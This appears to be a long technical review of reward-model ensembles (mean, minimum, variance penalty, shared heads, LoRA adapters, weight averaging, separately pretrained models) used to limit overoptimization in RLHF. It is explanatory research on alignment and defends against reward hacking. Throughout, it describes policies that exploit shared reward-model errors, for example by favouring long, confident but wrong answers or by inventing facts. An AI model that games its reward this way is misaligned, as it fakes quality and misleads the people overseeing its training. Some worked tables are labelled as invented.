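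Suppose a user asks how to remove limescale from a kettle, and the policy can write three answers. The first is short and correct, with a true reward of 1. The second trails off into a list of kettle brands, and only one member overrates it. The third is long, confident and wrong, and all five members overrate it because they have learned to favour long, confident answers. The second and third have a true reward of 0. All numbers are invented, and λ is 0.5.

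| Answer | Scores of the five members | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| List of brands | 6.0, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1, −0.2 | 1.2 | −0.2 | −1.7 |
| Long and wrong | 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

The first member gives the list of brands a score of 6.0. Averaging over the ensemble lowers this to 1.2, which is still higher than the correct answer's score. Taking the minimum or penalising variance ranks the list below the correct answer, but all three rules rank the long, wrong answer first.

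The same arithmetic works for errors of any size. If one member overrates an answer by E and the others score it correctly, the mean rises by E/k. Averaging therefore makes hacking harder but sets no limit on it, since an optimizer can look for an answer with a larger E. The minimum doesn't rise at all. Under the variance penalty the reward changes by

E/k − λ·E²·(k−1)/k²,

which is 0.2E − 0.08E² for five members and λ = 0.5. This is never more than 0.125, and it turns negative once E exceeds 2.5, so large errors by a single member lower the reward.

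The two conservative rules differ when most members are wrong. If four of the five overrate an answer by 3, the variance is the same as if only one did, but the mean rises four times as much. The variance-penalized reward therefore rises by about 1.7, while the minimum doesn't change. Both rules also penalize good answers that a single member underrates. An excellent answer with scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and −3 has a mean of 0.2, a minimum of −3 and a variance-penalized reward of about −1.1, so the policy would learn to avoid it. Coste and colleagues warn that using the minimum can reduce performance because it is so conservative.

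No choice of rule would have caught the long, wrong answer. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the members' scores alone can't reveal the part of the error that all members share. If the true quality were higher by some amount and the shared error lower by the same amount, every score would be unchanged. Five scores around 3 could belong to an excellent answer that the members judge correctly or to a worthless one that they all overrate by 3. Telling these apart takes evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a person's check against the instructions.

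Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules are versions of one formula. They treat the members' scores as equally likely values of the true reward and imagine an adversary who moves probability towards the low ones. The adversary pays β times the KL divergence of the change. The worst reward the adversary can achieve, counting this cost, is

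−β · log(average of e^(−r/β) over the members).

When β is very large, the adversary can barely change the probabilities, so the result is the mean. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the lowest score, so the result is the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

The scores from five reward models rarely look normally distributed. For the list of brands at β = 1, the full formula gives 0.21, but the variance penalty with the matching λ of 0.5 gives −1.7. That is well below the lowest member's score, so no reweighting of the five scores could produce it. Hahami and colleagues also calculate that a variance estimated from five normally distributed scores has a relative error of about 71%. An optimizer could exploit this by finding outputs on which the five members agree by chance.

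They suggest also using the policy's KL penalty coefficient as β, though they note that the two need not be equal. A KL coefficient of 0.01, which worked well in the Pythia experiment, would then give λ = 50, while Coste and colleagues report results with λ = 0.1 and 0.5. The formula relates the rules to each other but is much less useful for choosing λ.

### Best-of-n up to 12,500 samples

For best-of-n, Coste and colleagues drew up to 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, or about 8.4 nats. With the 44-million-parameter reward models, neither conservative rule showed overoptimization, whether the labels were clean or noisy. The mean showed none with clean labels either, but it overoptimized with noisy ones. This may be because, as in the kettle example, a large enough error in one member can outweigh the other members' scores in the average.

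The result with clean labels is weak evidence that ensembles prevent overoptimization, because performance hardly declined even without an ensemble. Coste and colleagues found it difficult to observe overoptimization at all without label noise, because they lacked the resources to draw enough samples.

With clean labels, the ensembles' gold scores at 12,500 samples were up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models. With noisy labels, they were up to about 75% higher, though the abstract gives the largest improvement as 70%. These percentages are hard to interpret because reward scores have no natural zero, and the same gain is a larger percentage of a score closer to zero. The gold scores for single reward models trained on noisy labels had also already peaked by 12,500 samples, so using fewer samples would have recovered part of the difference.

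Win rates avoid the problem with the zero point. With noisy labels and reward models of 44 million parameters, the ensembles' chosen answers had higher gold scores than a single reward model's on about 58% of prompts, where 50% would mean no difference. This modest majority is consistent with a large gain in the average score if single reward models sometimes pick very bad answers that the ensembles avoid.

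### Reinforcement learning with a small KL penalty

In the main PPO experiments, the policy trained for 3,000 steps. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization and gave the best final gold scores, but the gold score still declined during training. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented the decline without notable loss of performance. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent the decline, which lowered the final gold score significantly.

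This twentyfold difference is probably the most useful finding for developers, because a defence that works with a weaker penalty leaves the policy more room to improve.

Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the members disagreed about the policy's outputs. When the policy trained on the mean, the variance among members grew almost threefold with clean labels and about 2.5-fold with noisy ones. With the variance penalty at λ = 0.1 and noisy labels, it grew by only about 20%. So a policy that trains on the mean moves towards outputs on which the members disagree, as it would if it were exploiting individual members' errors. The small increase under the variance penalty is less informative, because that policy was trained directly to keep variance low. The outputs' gold scores are better evidence that they were good.

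In a longer run of 10,000 steps with noisy labels and a KL coefficient of 0.01, the ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their best level. Coste and colleagues conclude that ensembles remove the need for early stopping, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one setting. At the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective with this coefficient, overrating an output by 0.1 in the combined reward would multiply its probability relative to an equally good output by about 22,000. A penalty this weak can't keep a policy from exploiting an error that the ensemble members share, so the run shows only that PPO did not find a damaging one in 10,000 steps.

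Going from three ensemble members to four made a noticeable difference, but a fifth usually added little. Most reasonable values of λ worked about equally well, and the ensembles still helped when 35% of the labels were wrong.

They helped with reward models of all three sizes and with different amounts of training data, so their gains added to those from larger models and more data. The table gives each rule's win rate against single reward models of the same size, with 25% label noise.

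| Reward model | Method | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Best-of-n | 57.7% | 58.8% | 61.3% |
| 7 million | PPO | 50.8% | 57.9% | 59.0% |
| 44 million | Best-of-n | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| 44 million | PPO | 60.2% | 62.2% | 63.0% |
| 1.3 billion | Best-of-n | 72.3% | 71.2% | 73.8% |
| 1.3 billion | PPO | 56.2% | 62.9% | 63.1% |

The policy trained for 6,000 PPO steps against the largest reward models because it changed more slowly with them. The PPO figures vary by about three or four percentage points depending on which single reward model is used for comparison, so the small differences between the two conservative rules are weak evidence that either is better. The mean is clearly weaker in two of the PPO rows, and with 7-million-parameter reward models it was barely better than using no ensemble.

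An ensemble of five 44-million-parameter reward models takes about as much compute to run as a single reward model with 220 million parameters. Coste and colleagues tested no single reward model between 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, so their results show that an ensemble improves on one of its own members, but not whether it is a better use of the same compute than a larger reward model.

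Sample answers from the PPO policies give some idea of what the ensembles corrected. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained against a single reward model named the right one, then repeatedly said that it was a major hub for a variety of airlines. The ensemble-trained policies gave shorter answers without the repetition. But the one trained on the ensemble's minimum score placed the airport about 43 miles away, and the one trained with the variance penalty placed it about 70 miles east of the city. It is about 14 miles south of downtown. A small policy may not have learned the distance, but on this prompt training against an ensemble did not stop it from making one up.

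### Why random label noise suits an ensemble

The ensembles improved final scores most when the labels were noisy. This noise came from reversing labels at random, which does not favour any particular type of answer. Suppose that the gold model always prefers A to B and that 25% of the labels are wrong. A reward model with unlimited data would learn that A wins 75% of the time, which in the Bradley-Terry formula is a score difference of log 3, or about 1.1. With 35% of the labels wrong, the difference would shrink to about 0.6, but A would still score higher.

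With limited data, the reversed labels don't balance out for every type of answer, and over five passes a network may start to memorize some of them. All five members are trained on the same reversed labels, so they share part of the resulting error. But different seeds can make the members generalize from those labels differently, and the part of the error that differs between them shrinks when their scores are combined. The measurements fit this explanation, since from the start of training the members disagreed much more when the labels were noisy.

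An uncertainty-based rule works best when errors are independent and their typical size is known. Banerjee and colleagues simulated a choice among three options in which the worst option had the noisiest reward estimate. A policy that ignored the noise did worse than choosing at random in 39% of trials, while a policy that moved less towards options with uncertain estimates did so in less than 1%.

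Suppose instead that the labels have a systematic bias, with annotators choosing the longer of two equally good answers 75% of the time. With unlimited data, every member would learn to score the longer answer about 1.1 higher, and none of the three rules would correct this. *AlpacaFarm* reports that the 13 crowdworkers whose judgements it used for validation seemed to prefer longer outputs. Reversing a quarter of the labels reproduces how often human annotators disagree, but not the biases they share.

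As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, exploiting the gold model's own errors doesn't count as reward hacking, so a policy that did this would appear to improve.

### From 2023 to later tests

The experiments also covered a limited range of optimization, with best-of-n stopping at 8.4 nats, compared with about 10 in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. Their formula puts the peak further out for better reward models, so an ensemble whose gold score is still level or rising at 8.4 nats could peak later. The results show that the ensembles delayed overoptimization, but not that they would prevent it under stronger optimization. The settings also may not transfer to training with human feedback, since *AlpacaFarm* reports that it needs different hyperparameters from training with simulated feedback.

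These experiments used only comparisons collected before policy training and kept the reward models fixed during it. Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles would help as much if developers kept collecting comparisons and retraining the reward models. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using the same gold model and a 410-million-parameter policy. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated new answers, the gold model labelled them, and the researchers trained a new reward model on the labels. The ensemble combined the reward models from all rounds so far, so its members differed in their training data as well as their seeds.

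With reward models built on a 70-million-parameter Pythia network, the mean of this ensemble was not significantly better than the latest reward model alone. Training one reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. When Wolf and colleagues switched to a 160-million-parameter network, the ensemble's mean and minimum improved substantially and came close to that result by the fourth round. Fresh data helped more than combining reward models in this setting, but some overoptimization remained after four rounds in every version they tried.

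On human preference data, a harder test, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the members made similar errors. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, reports that ensembles are still the predominant method and that in the simplest ones the members differ only in their random seeds. It also found that the model's size and the network it was trained from had the largest effect on the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

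Running five full reward models on every output also takes a lot of compute and may not be necessary. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three scalar heads on one shared network reached gold scores similar to those of three separate reward models.

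## Cheaper ensembles: shared networks, adapters and averaged weights

During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores every output the policy generates. An ensemble of k separate reward models therefore needs k networks in memory and k forward passes per output. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) measured training and scoring times for reward models built on TinyLlama, a network with 1.1 billion parameters. One reward model took about an hour to train and 382 milliseconds to score a batch of 32 outputs. An ensemble of four took about four hours to train and 1,544 milliseconds to score a batch.

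Memory can be the harder limit. For *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) wanted to run PPO against three reward models with 7 billion parameters each, but had to drop the experiment because it needed too much memory. At two bytes per parameter, the reward models' weights alone fill 42 gigabytes, and PPO also has to hold the policy and its other networks.

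Designs that need fewer computing resources either share most of one network among the members or merge the members into a single network before the policy trains. Apart from UMM-RM, the experiments below date from 2024 or slightly earlier. They use models that are old and small by 2026 standards, so the exact numbers are now mostly of historical interest.

### One network with several heads

The design that needs the least memory and compute trains one network with several scalar heads. If the network has M parameters and each head has L, k separate reward models need k(M + L) parameters, while k heads on one network need M + kL. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama network a head has about 4,000 parameters, so extra heads take up almost no memory. They also add almost no time, because they all use the output of the same forward pass.

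*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* tested a reward model with three heads, using the lowest of their scores as the reward. The policy and the reward model each had 1.3 billion parameters, and a gold reward model with 6.7 billion stood in for the true reward. PPO ran for 15 epochs, long enough for the gold reward to rise and then fall when the policy trained against a single reward model. The three heads gave better gold rewards than the single model. They also matched three separate reward models, although they trained for one pass over the preference data and each separate model trained for three. All the networks were OPT models, so the gold model may share some of the smaller reward models' mistakes.

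The shared network limits what the heads can correct. Let f(x) be the list of features that the network computes for an output x, and let wᵢ be the weights of head i. The head's score is wᵢ · f(x), and two heads disagree by

(wᵢ − wⱼ) · f(x).

If the shared network produces the same features for a worthless answer as for a good one, each head must score the two answers equally. Combining the heads' scores, by any rule, then gives both answers the same result.

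Heads can still disagree usefully about unfamiliar outputs. If, to simplify, the shared network is frozen and the heads train by plain gradient descent, training changes a head's weights only along directions in which the features of the training pairs differ. The weights keep their random starting values in all other directions. The heads would therefore agree on familiar outputs but disagree on outputs with new kinds of features, and taking the minimum score would penalize those outputs. In the experiment, the network trained along with the heads, so this argument only roughly explains why the method might work.

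Earlier evidence was less encouraging. Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that an ensemble of heads on a shared network was better calibrated than a single model, but that its disagreement was only weakly related to its errors. *Scalable Ensembling* suggests that the results may differ because Gleave and Irving studied summaries, while the newer experiment used more open-ended questions.

### Adapters that learn to differ

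Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) gives each member some weights of its own inside the network. It freezes a weight matrix and adds an adapter, the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, and a rank-8 adapter for it has 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. If each member's adapters have A parameters in total, an ensemble of k members has M + kL + kA parameters.

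Adapters save memory but much less time. They change the network's intermediate results, so each member still needs its own forward pass.

Zhang and colleagues compared ensembles of heads with ensembles of adapters, each with three members, on a 7-billion-parameter Llama network. Training only the adapters and heads worked poorly because the underlying network had never learned to predict rewards. They therefore first trained the whole network with three heads on one preference dataset, then trained the adapters and heads on a second dataset with human labels. They used GPT-4 as a stand-in for the true reward, having it compare the policy's answers with those of a GPT-3 baseline.

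Every ensemble achieved higher win rates than a single reward model. In best-of-n with up to 200 answers, adapters and three separate reward models did best. In PPO, where the separate models didn't fit into memory, adapters did better than heads.

The advantage of adapters over heads is uncertain. On MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations, the adapter-trained policy scored 4.35 and the head-trained one 4.20, a difference about as large as the reported uncertainty. The adapters were also trained on the two datasets in sequence, with the human labels last, which may have helped them. A third score, 4.16, is labelled as coming from an ensemble of separate reward models, but Zhang and colleagues could not run that ensemble with PPO, so the score may belong to a single reward model.

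These experiments also provide little evidence about overoptimization. Best-of-200 moves the policy by at most 4.3 nats, and the discussion of the PPO results covers which method performs best but not when true reward begins to fall.

In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did look for the decline. They found that ordinary adapters were too similar for their disagreement to be a good warning signal, so they added a term to the training loss to make the adapters differ more.

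The term works on the first thin matrix of each adapter, which determines what information the adapter takes from its input. Zhai and colleagues stack these matrices for all members into one tall matrix. Its rank equals that of a single member's matrix if the members are identical, and the sum of the members' ranks if they are all independent. Rank is hard to optimize directly, so they instead increase the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the stacked matrix's singular values. They divide it by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so that scaling up the weights does not increase the result.

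In a small example, two members each have a single-row matrix. If both rows are (1, 0), the singular values are √2 and 0, and the ratio is √2/√2 = 1. If the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both singular values are 1 and the ratio is 2/√2, or about 1.41, so the term favours the second pair.

Members with different weights can still make the same judgements. For example, two adapters can use different parts of the input and both reward length. The ranking loss in this method also applies only to the average of the members' scores, so no member has to rank the pairs correctly on its own.

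On held-out human preferences, five diverse adapters on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 network ranked 72.0% of pairs correctly, compared with 71.0% for five ordinary adapters and 68.5% for one fully fine-tuned reward model. With a much smaller OPT network, all three scored between 69.4% and 69.7%. Calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was near 0.5 in every case, so none of the ensembles was well calibrated by this measure.

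The policy experiments are more informative. For summaries, Zhai and colleagues used a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, reward models built on a 350-million-parameter network, and a 6-billion-parameter gold model that also relabelled the training pairs. The policy still overoptimized significantly when trained on the mean score of the five diverse adapters, but its gold score no longer declined when they subtracted a multiple of the scores' standard deviation from that mean.

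They argue that a KL penalty can't replace a penalty on disagreement. The KL penalty on an output depends on how much more probable the output has become, so it doesn't penalise a bad answer that the new policy writes no more often than the old one. A penalty on disagreement can still apply to that answer if the adapters score it differently.

The full method also beat ordinary RLHF with one fully fine-tuned reward model on summaries and question answering. The gold model that scored the question-answering policies had only 3 billion parameters, fewer than the 7 billion in each reward model used to train them. Zhai and colleagues chose it because it had been trained on more preference data. They did not compare their adapters with five separate reward models, and they note that the method may penalise good answers just outside the training data too heavily.

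Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation made no significant difference. Their training included no term to make the adapters differ, so there may have been little disagreement to penalize. Their policies may also not have moved far enough for the penalty to matter.

### Averaging the weights themselves

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, removed the extra cost during policy training altogether. They fine-tuned several reward models from one pretrained network and averaged their parameters, position by position, into a single reward model:

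merged weights = (φ₁ + … + φ_k) / k.

The merged model needs as much memory and time as one member.

Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks would normally produce a useless network. Hidden units can appear in any order, so averaging might mix a unit that detects politeness in one network with a unit that detects dates in the other. Fine-tuned copies of one network start with the same units in the same places, and their weights usually change only a little. Earlier research had found that interpolating between the weights of two such copies gives a network at least as accurate as the same interpolation between their accuracies would predict. This property, called linear mode connectivity, does not hold for networks trained from scratch, even if they begin with the same random weights.

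If the copies' weights are close together, averaging the weights gives nearly the same result as averaging the scores. Each copy's weights equal the average plus a small deviation. These deviations sum to zero, so their first-order effects on the average score cancel. This leaves only second-order effects, which depend on the squares and products of the deviations.

The copies must still differ somewhat, or averaging them would achieve nothing. Ramé and colleagues varied the data order, learning rate and dropout rate, and started the reward models from different checkpoints of the same earlier fine-tuning run.

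They explain the remaining difference between the two kinds of averaging with a simplified model. Each reward model has two layers, and a run learns a feature either in both layers or in neither. If a fraction p of the runs learn a feature, its strength in the averaged scores is p. Averaging the weights instead reduces the feature's strength to p in each layer, and the layers multiply, so its overall strength is p². Few runs memorize a wrong label in the same way, so averaging weights suppresses it more than averaging scores does.

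The fractions in the following table are invented.

| Feature | Runs that learn it | Weight after averaging scores | Weight after averaging weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subtle signs of accuracy | 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| A memorized wrong label | 20% | 0.20 | 0.04 |

Merging nearly eliminates the influence of the wrong label, but it also reduces the weight on the subtle signs of accuracy. Length, which every run has learned, now counts 2.8 times as much as those signs, up from 1.7 times. On this model, merging can make a universal bias more influential relative to a good feature that only some runs pick up. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every member relies mainly on length, the merged model probably will too.

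In the kettle example, one member's score of 6.0 for the list of brands lifted the mean above the correct answer's 1.0. By the same arithmetic, the merged score in the two-layer model would be 6.0/25, or 0.24, and the correct answer would win. The long, wrong answer that all five members overrated would still score 3.0. Merging also doesn't put a ceiling on the damage from a single member, since the correct answer would still lose its lead to an error 25 times as large as its score.

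To test merging under label noise, Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels. The merged model reproduced fewer of the swapped labels than the average of the scores did, but it was also slightly less accurate on the correct training labels. It was more accurate on summaries from new policies, though in their main example the gain was less than a percentage point, with all accuracies around 71%. These tests measured accuracy on fixed pairs, not performance under optimization.

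Ramé and colleagues conclude in WARM that averaging the scores of several reward models doesn't make them robust to label noise. But they compare weight averaging only with score averaging, so they don't show that it is better than taking the minimum score or penalising variance between scores. Coste and colleagues found that these two methods worked better than score averaging when labels were noisy.

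### The reported win rates, and longer training

The WARM experiments used Google's PaLM models on summaries of Reddit posts. They used two models, rather than human graders, to approximate the true reward. A large PaLM model supplied the training labels and later compared pairs of summaries. A control reward model, larger than the proxy reward models and pretrained separately, scored summaries individually.

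In best-of-n sampling with up to 1,000 candidates, summaries chosen by a merge of six reward models beat randomly chosen ones in up to 92.5% of comparisons. In reinforcement learning, a policy trained against the same merged model for 3,500 steps beat the starting policy in 99.8% of comparisons, and beat a policy trained for 3,000 steps against the best single reward model in 79.4%. The 3,500-step policy had the highest win rate against the starting policy, so these figures describe performance near a peak.

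With longer training, control reward eventually collapsed for the merged models too, though later than for single ones. Merging ten reward models instead of six delayed the collapse further but did not raise the peak, perhaps because the four additional models were less accurate. The runs covered KL divergences of several hundred nats, far more than best-of-n can reach, which makes them a serious test of the method.

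The evidence comparing merged weights with ordinary ensembles is weaker. Ramé and colleagues averaged the scores of only two reward models, because using more would have taken too many resources. With two members each, merging weights gave clearly higher control rewards in reinforcement learning than averaging scores. They did not compare their merge of six models with a score ensemble of six. The saving also comes only after training, because a developer still has to train every member. Ramé and colleagues trained ten and merged the best ones.

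### Merging experts inside one reward model

UMM-RM gets its diversity from a single training run. It uses a mixture of experts, a network in which some layers contain several blocks, called experts, and a router chooses which of them process each token. Fu and Xue start from an ordinary language model and make eight copies of the feed-forward block in each of these layers. One copy, the shared expert, is always active and has a weight of 0.75. The router chooses two, four or six of the other seven, and the chosen experts split the remaining 0.25.

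After training the model on preference data, Fu and Xue merge its eight experts into one block by taking a weighted average of their parameters. The shared expert keeps its weight of 0.75, and a short calibration on 1,000 preference pairs sets the other weights. The merged reward model took about two hours to train in total, twice as long as an ordinary one. Both scored a batch in 382 milliseconds, compared with 914 milliseconds for the unmerged mixture.

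The baselines were an ordinary reward model, a WARM merge of three models, and ensembles of four models that used the mean, the minimum or the variance penalty. The policy trained for 3,000 PPO steps, and a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 reward model provided the gold scores. This gold model was trained on the same preference data as the proxies, so both could inherit any bias in those labels.

With TinyLlama, the gold score under the ordinary reward model rose early and then collapsed. Under the merged mixtures it rose higher and declined less, and the versions with four or six active experts generally stayed above all the ensembles and WARM. With six active experts, merging saved computing time, but the gold score reached a higher peak and then fell, while the unmerged mixture's score generally kept rising throughout the run. With four active experts the merged version did better than the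 unmerged one, so merging doesn't consistently make results worse.

The results also depended on the weight of the shared expert. At 0.1, the proxy score rose late in training while the gold score fell, and at 0.9 the final gold score was the lowest of the four settings. A developer who chose the weight by peak gold score would have picked 0.75, but 0.5 gave the highest final score.

GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model, compared the final policies' answers. With six active experts, the policy trained with UMM-RM won 36.4% of comparisons against the policy trained with the ordinary reward model and lost 21.3%, with the rest tied. Against the policy trained with the mean of four reward models, it won 22.0% and lost 17.6%. With four active experts, this result reversed, with 11.8% wins and 17.1% losses. UMM-RM therefore roughly matches a four-member ensemble with a quarter of the scoring compute,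 but these figures don't establish that it is better.

The tests on held-out human preferences are harder to interpret. On one set of helpfulness comparisons, where guessing would give 50%, the ordinary TinyLlama reward model ranked 44.6% of pairs correctly, the mean of four ranked 55.0%, and the merged mixture 57.6%. With a small Qwen model, merging raised accuracy on harmlessness from 38.6% to 50.8%, a large gain, but only to chance level. These reward models are too weak for their accuracy to indicate how a good one would behave under optimization.

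### What merging removes

In the longer policy runs, the methods that used disagreement best avoided a decline. With the adapters of Zhai and colleagues, the policy overoptimized when the reward was the adapters' mean, but not when disagreement lowered the reward. The minimum of three heads did as well as the minimum of three separate models. Policies trained with WARM and the merged UMM-RM, which each produce a single score, peaked and then declined. The models, tasks and training lengths differed too much for a controlled comparison, but the results fit the theory, since a merged model can at best imitate an average.

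A merged model also can't show disagreement between its members. In a score ensemble, disagreement may appear as the policy drifts away from the data, and a developer can penalize it or treat it as a warning and stop the run. Ramé and colleagues list the loss of this signal among WARM's limitations. A developer could keep the original members and score an occasional sample of outputs with them, which would take far less compute than scoring every output. This would restore the warning but not the penalty on each output.

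Neither disagreement nor averaging helps with an error that all members inherit from the same pretrained network. Heads and adapters share that network by design, and weight averaging works only because the members share it. Separate reward models can start from different pretrained networks, but this requires the compute of a full ensemble and usually additional pretraining.

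## Separately pretrained reward models, and the hacks they all reward

Each member of a pretrain ensemble comes from a separate pretraining run with its own random seed, so the members don't all inherit the errors of one network. Eisenstein and colleagues compared these ensembles with fine-tune ensembles, mostly using human preference data. The pretrain ensembles were more robust in most tests, but policies trained against them still learned several kinds of reward hacking.

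### Disagreement that barely tracks error

The case for separate pretraining goes back to a negative result by Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They wanted to use disagreement between ensemble members to find the comparisons that a reward model was likely to get wrong. They trained networks with 117 million, 417 million and 1.3 billion parameters on the summary comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues. Each ensemble member began as a copy of the same pretrained network with a new random final layer, and trained on a different random half of the comparisons. Training updated all the weights, not only those in the final layer.

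Disagreement among the ensemble members could separate two kinds of uncertainty. People may be split between two summaries of similar quality, in which case more labels would not settle the matter. Or the reward model may have been trained on too few summaries like these, in which case more labels would help. The members should give different predictions in the second case, because the training data does too little to constrain them.

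The first test used disagreement within the ensemble to select training data. From every 16 comparisons drawn at random, it selected the one on which the ensemble's members disagreed most, until it had 4,096 human labels. The resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons. Two other selection methods did no better.

For a more direct test, Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on all the human comparisons and treated its predictions as correct. They then trained ensembles on a subset of the data, with labels drawn from those predictions, so they could calculate the error on every comparison. The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its error rose from 0.25 with three members to a maximum of 0.36 with 42. Even at that maximum, disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error.

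A rule that penalizes disagreement between reward models depends on disagreement being correlated with error. When the correlation is weak, the rule lowers many correct scores and leaves many wrong ones unchanged.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the members of their ensemble were too similar because they all came from one pretrained network. Each member has to stay close to that network to benefit from what it has learned, but this may keep the members from differing much. They suggested that several smaller pretrained networks might estimate uncertainty better than one large network. They did not test this, and they had studied only summarization.

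### Twenty-five reward models for each task and size

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Each model had its own random seed, which determined its initial weights and the sample of web text it saw. They then fine-tuned every model five times on each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. A fine-tune ensemble consists of five reward models from the same pretraining run, and a pretrain ensemble consists of five from different runs.

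The experiments covered three tasks:

- **Reddit summaries.** The reward models learned from the human comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues.
- **Helpfulness.** The policy writes the next reply in a conversation with an assistant, and the reward models learned from human comparisons of such replies.
- **Factual news summaries.** The reward model estimates whether the summary follows from the article. It learned this from a general dataset of sentence pairs, without any preference labels.

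On the first two tasks, the scores needed a common zero point, because training on pairs leaves each member's zero point arbitrary for every prompt. Suppose three members score answer A at 1, 1 and −1, and score answer B at 0 each. The minimum is −1 for A and 0 for B, so B wins. Adding 10 to both of the third member's scores doesn't change the margin by which it scores B above A, but the minimum is now 1 for A and 0 for B, so A wins and the third member's scores no longer affect the result.

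The median has the same problem. If the members' zero points are far apart, the median is always the score of the member with the middle zero point, and the other two have no influence. The mean is safe for comparing answers to one prompt, because shifting a member's zero point changes every answer's mean by the same amount. Eisenstein and colleagues' penalty on the sum of each pair's scores keeps the zero points close together. The factuality models score each summary on its own, so they did not need this correction.

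### Agreement on familiar pairs, disagreement after optimization

On held-out data from the training distribution, the 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate, so a developer would have had little reason to prefer one based on accuracy. For Reddit summaries, the 3-billion-parameter models ranked 71.4% of pairs correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

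The differences appeared once Eisenstein and colleagues optimized against a single reward model. They used one model to pick the best of 64 summaries, then scored that summary with the others. The table gives the average scores.

| Size | Random summary | Best of 64, scored by the model that chose it | Scored by models from the same pretraining | Scored by models from other pretrainings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
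| 220 million | 0.60 | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 |
| 770 million | 0.79 | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 |
| 3 billion | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

Reward models with 3 billion parameters scored the summaries they chose 2.21 points higher than random ones. The gain was 89% as large when other models from the same pretraining run scored the summaries, and only 76% as large when models from different runs did. The share of the gain that disappeared under models from different runs was 20% for the smallest models and about a quarter for the two larger sizes, so it did not shrink with scale.

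This matters because researchers often check a policy by training it against one reward model and grading it with another. Eisenstein and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that used two reward models trained on separate halves of the preference data. Both started from networks with the same pretraining data, so the second could have missed many of the first one's errors.

The models also often chose different summaries. Two 3-billion-parameter models from the same pretraining run picked the same summary out of 64 in 43% of cases, compared with 26% for two from different runs and 1.6% expected by chance. For the 220-million-parameter models, the figures were 59% for the same run and 30% for different runs. Changing the fine-tuning seed therefore produced more variety in the larger models, but still less than changing the pretraining seed did.

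During reinforcement learning on Reddit summaries, Eisenstein and colleagues regularly sampled five outputs per prompt and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rankings became less correlated as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak or the reward models came from different pretraining runs.

Newer evidence suggests that fine-tuning leaves much of the pretrained network's influence in place. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma, two families of openly available language models. The reward models scored single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and words about relationships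 lower. Earlier work had tested two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. The Llama-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom", and the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love".

Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the language models before any reward training. It also persisted when they trained their own reward models on both families with identical data and settings. When they compared the word probabilities of the instruction-tuned language models, the gap between "Freedom" and "Love" generally grew with model size, so there is no sign that scaling up removes it.

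These were one-word answers, and favouring "Love" over "Freedom" isn't an error, so the experiment doesn't measure reward hacking. It does support the view that reward models built on the same pretrained network share preferences. It also suggests that ensemble members from different model families would differ in ways that members of one family do not. Combining families would not remove preferences that both share. Relationship words, for example, made up an average of five of the ten top-scoring answers for the Gemma-based models and nearly four for the Llama-based ones.

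### Best-of-n, and five small models against one large one

Eisenstein and colleagues judged the ensembles with a larger model, T5-XXL, fine-tuned on each task's data. The win rate is the share of prompts on which this evaluator scored the selected output above one from the starting policy. The table gives win rates for the mean of five members, with n = 64 for Reddit summaries and n = 32 for helpfulness.

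| Task | Size of each member | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries | 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries | 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
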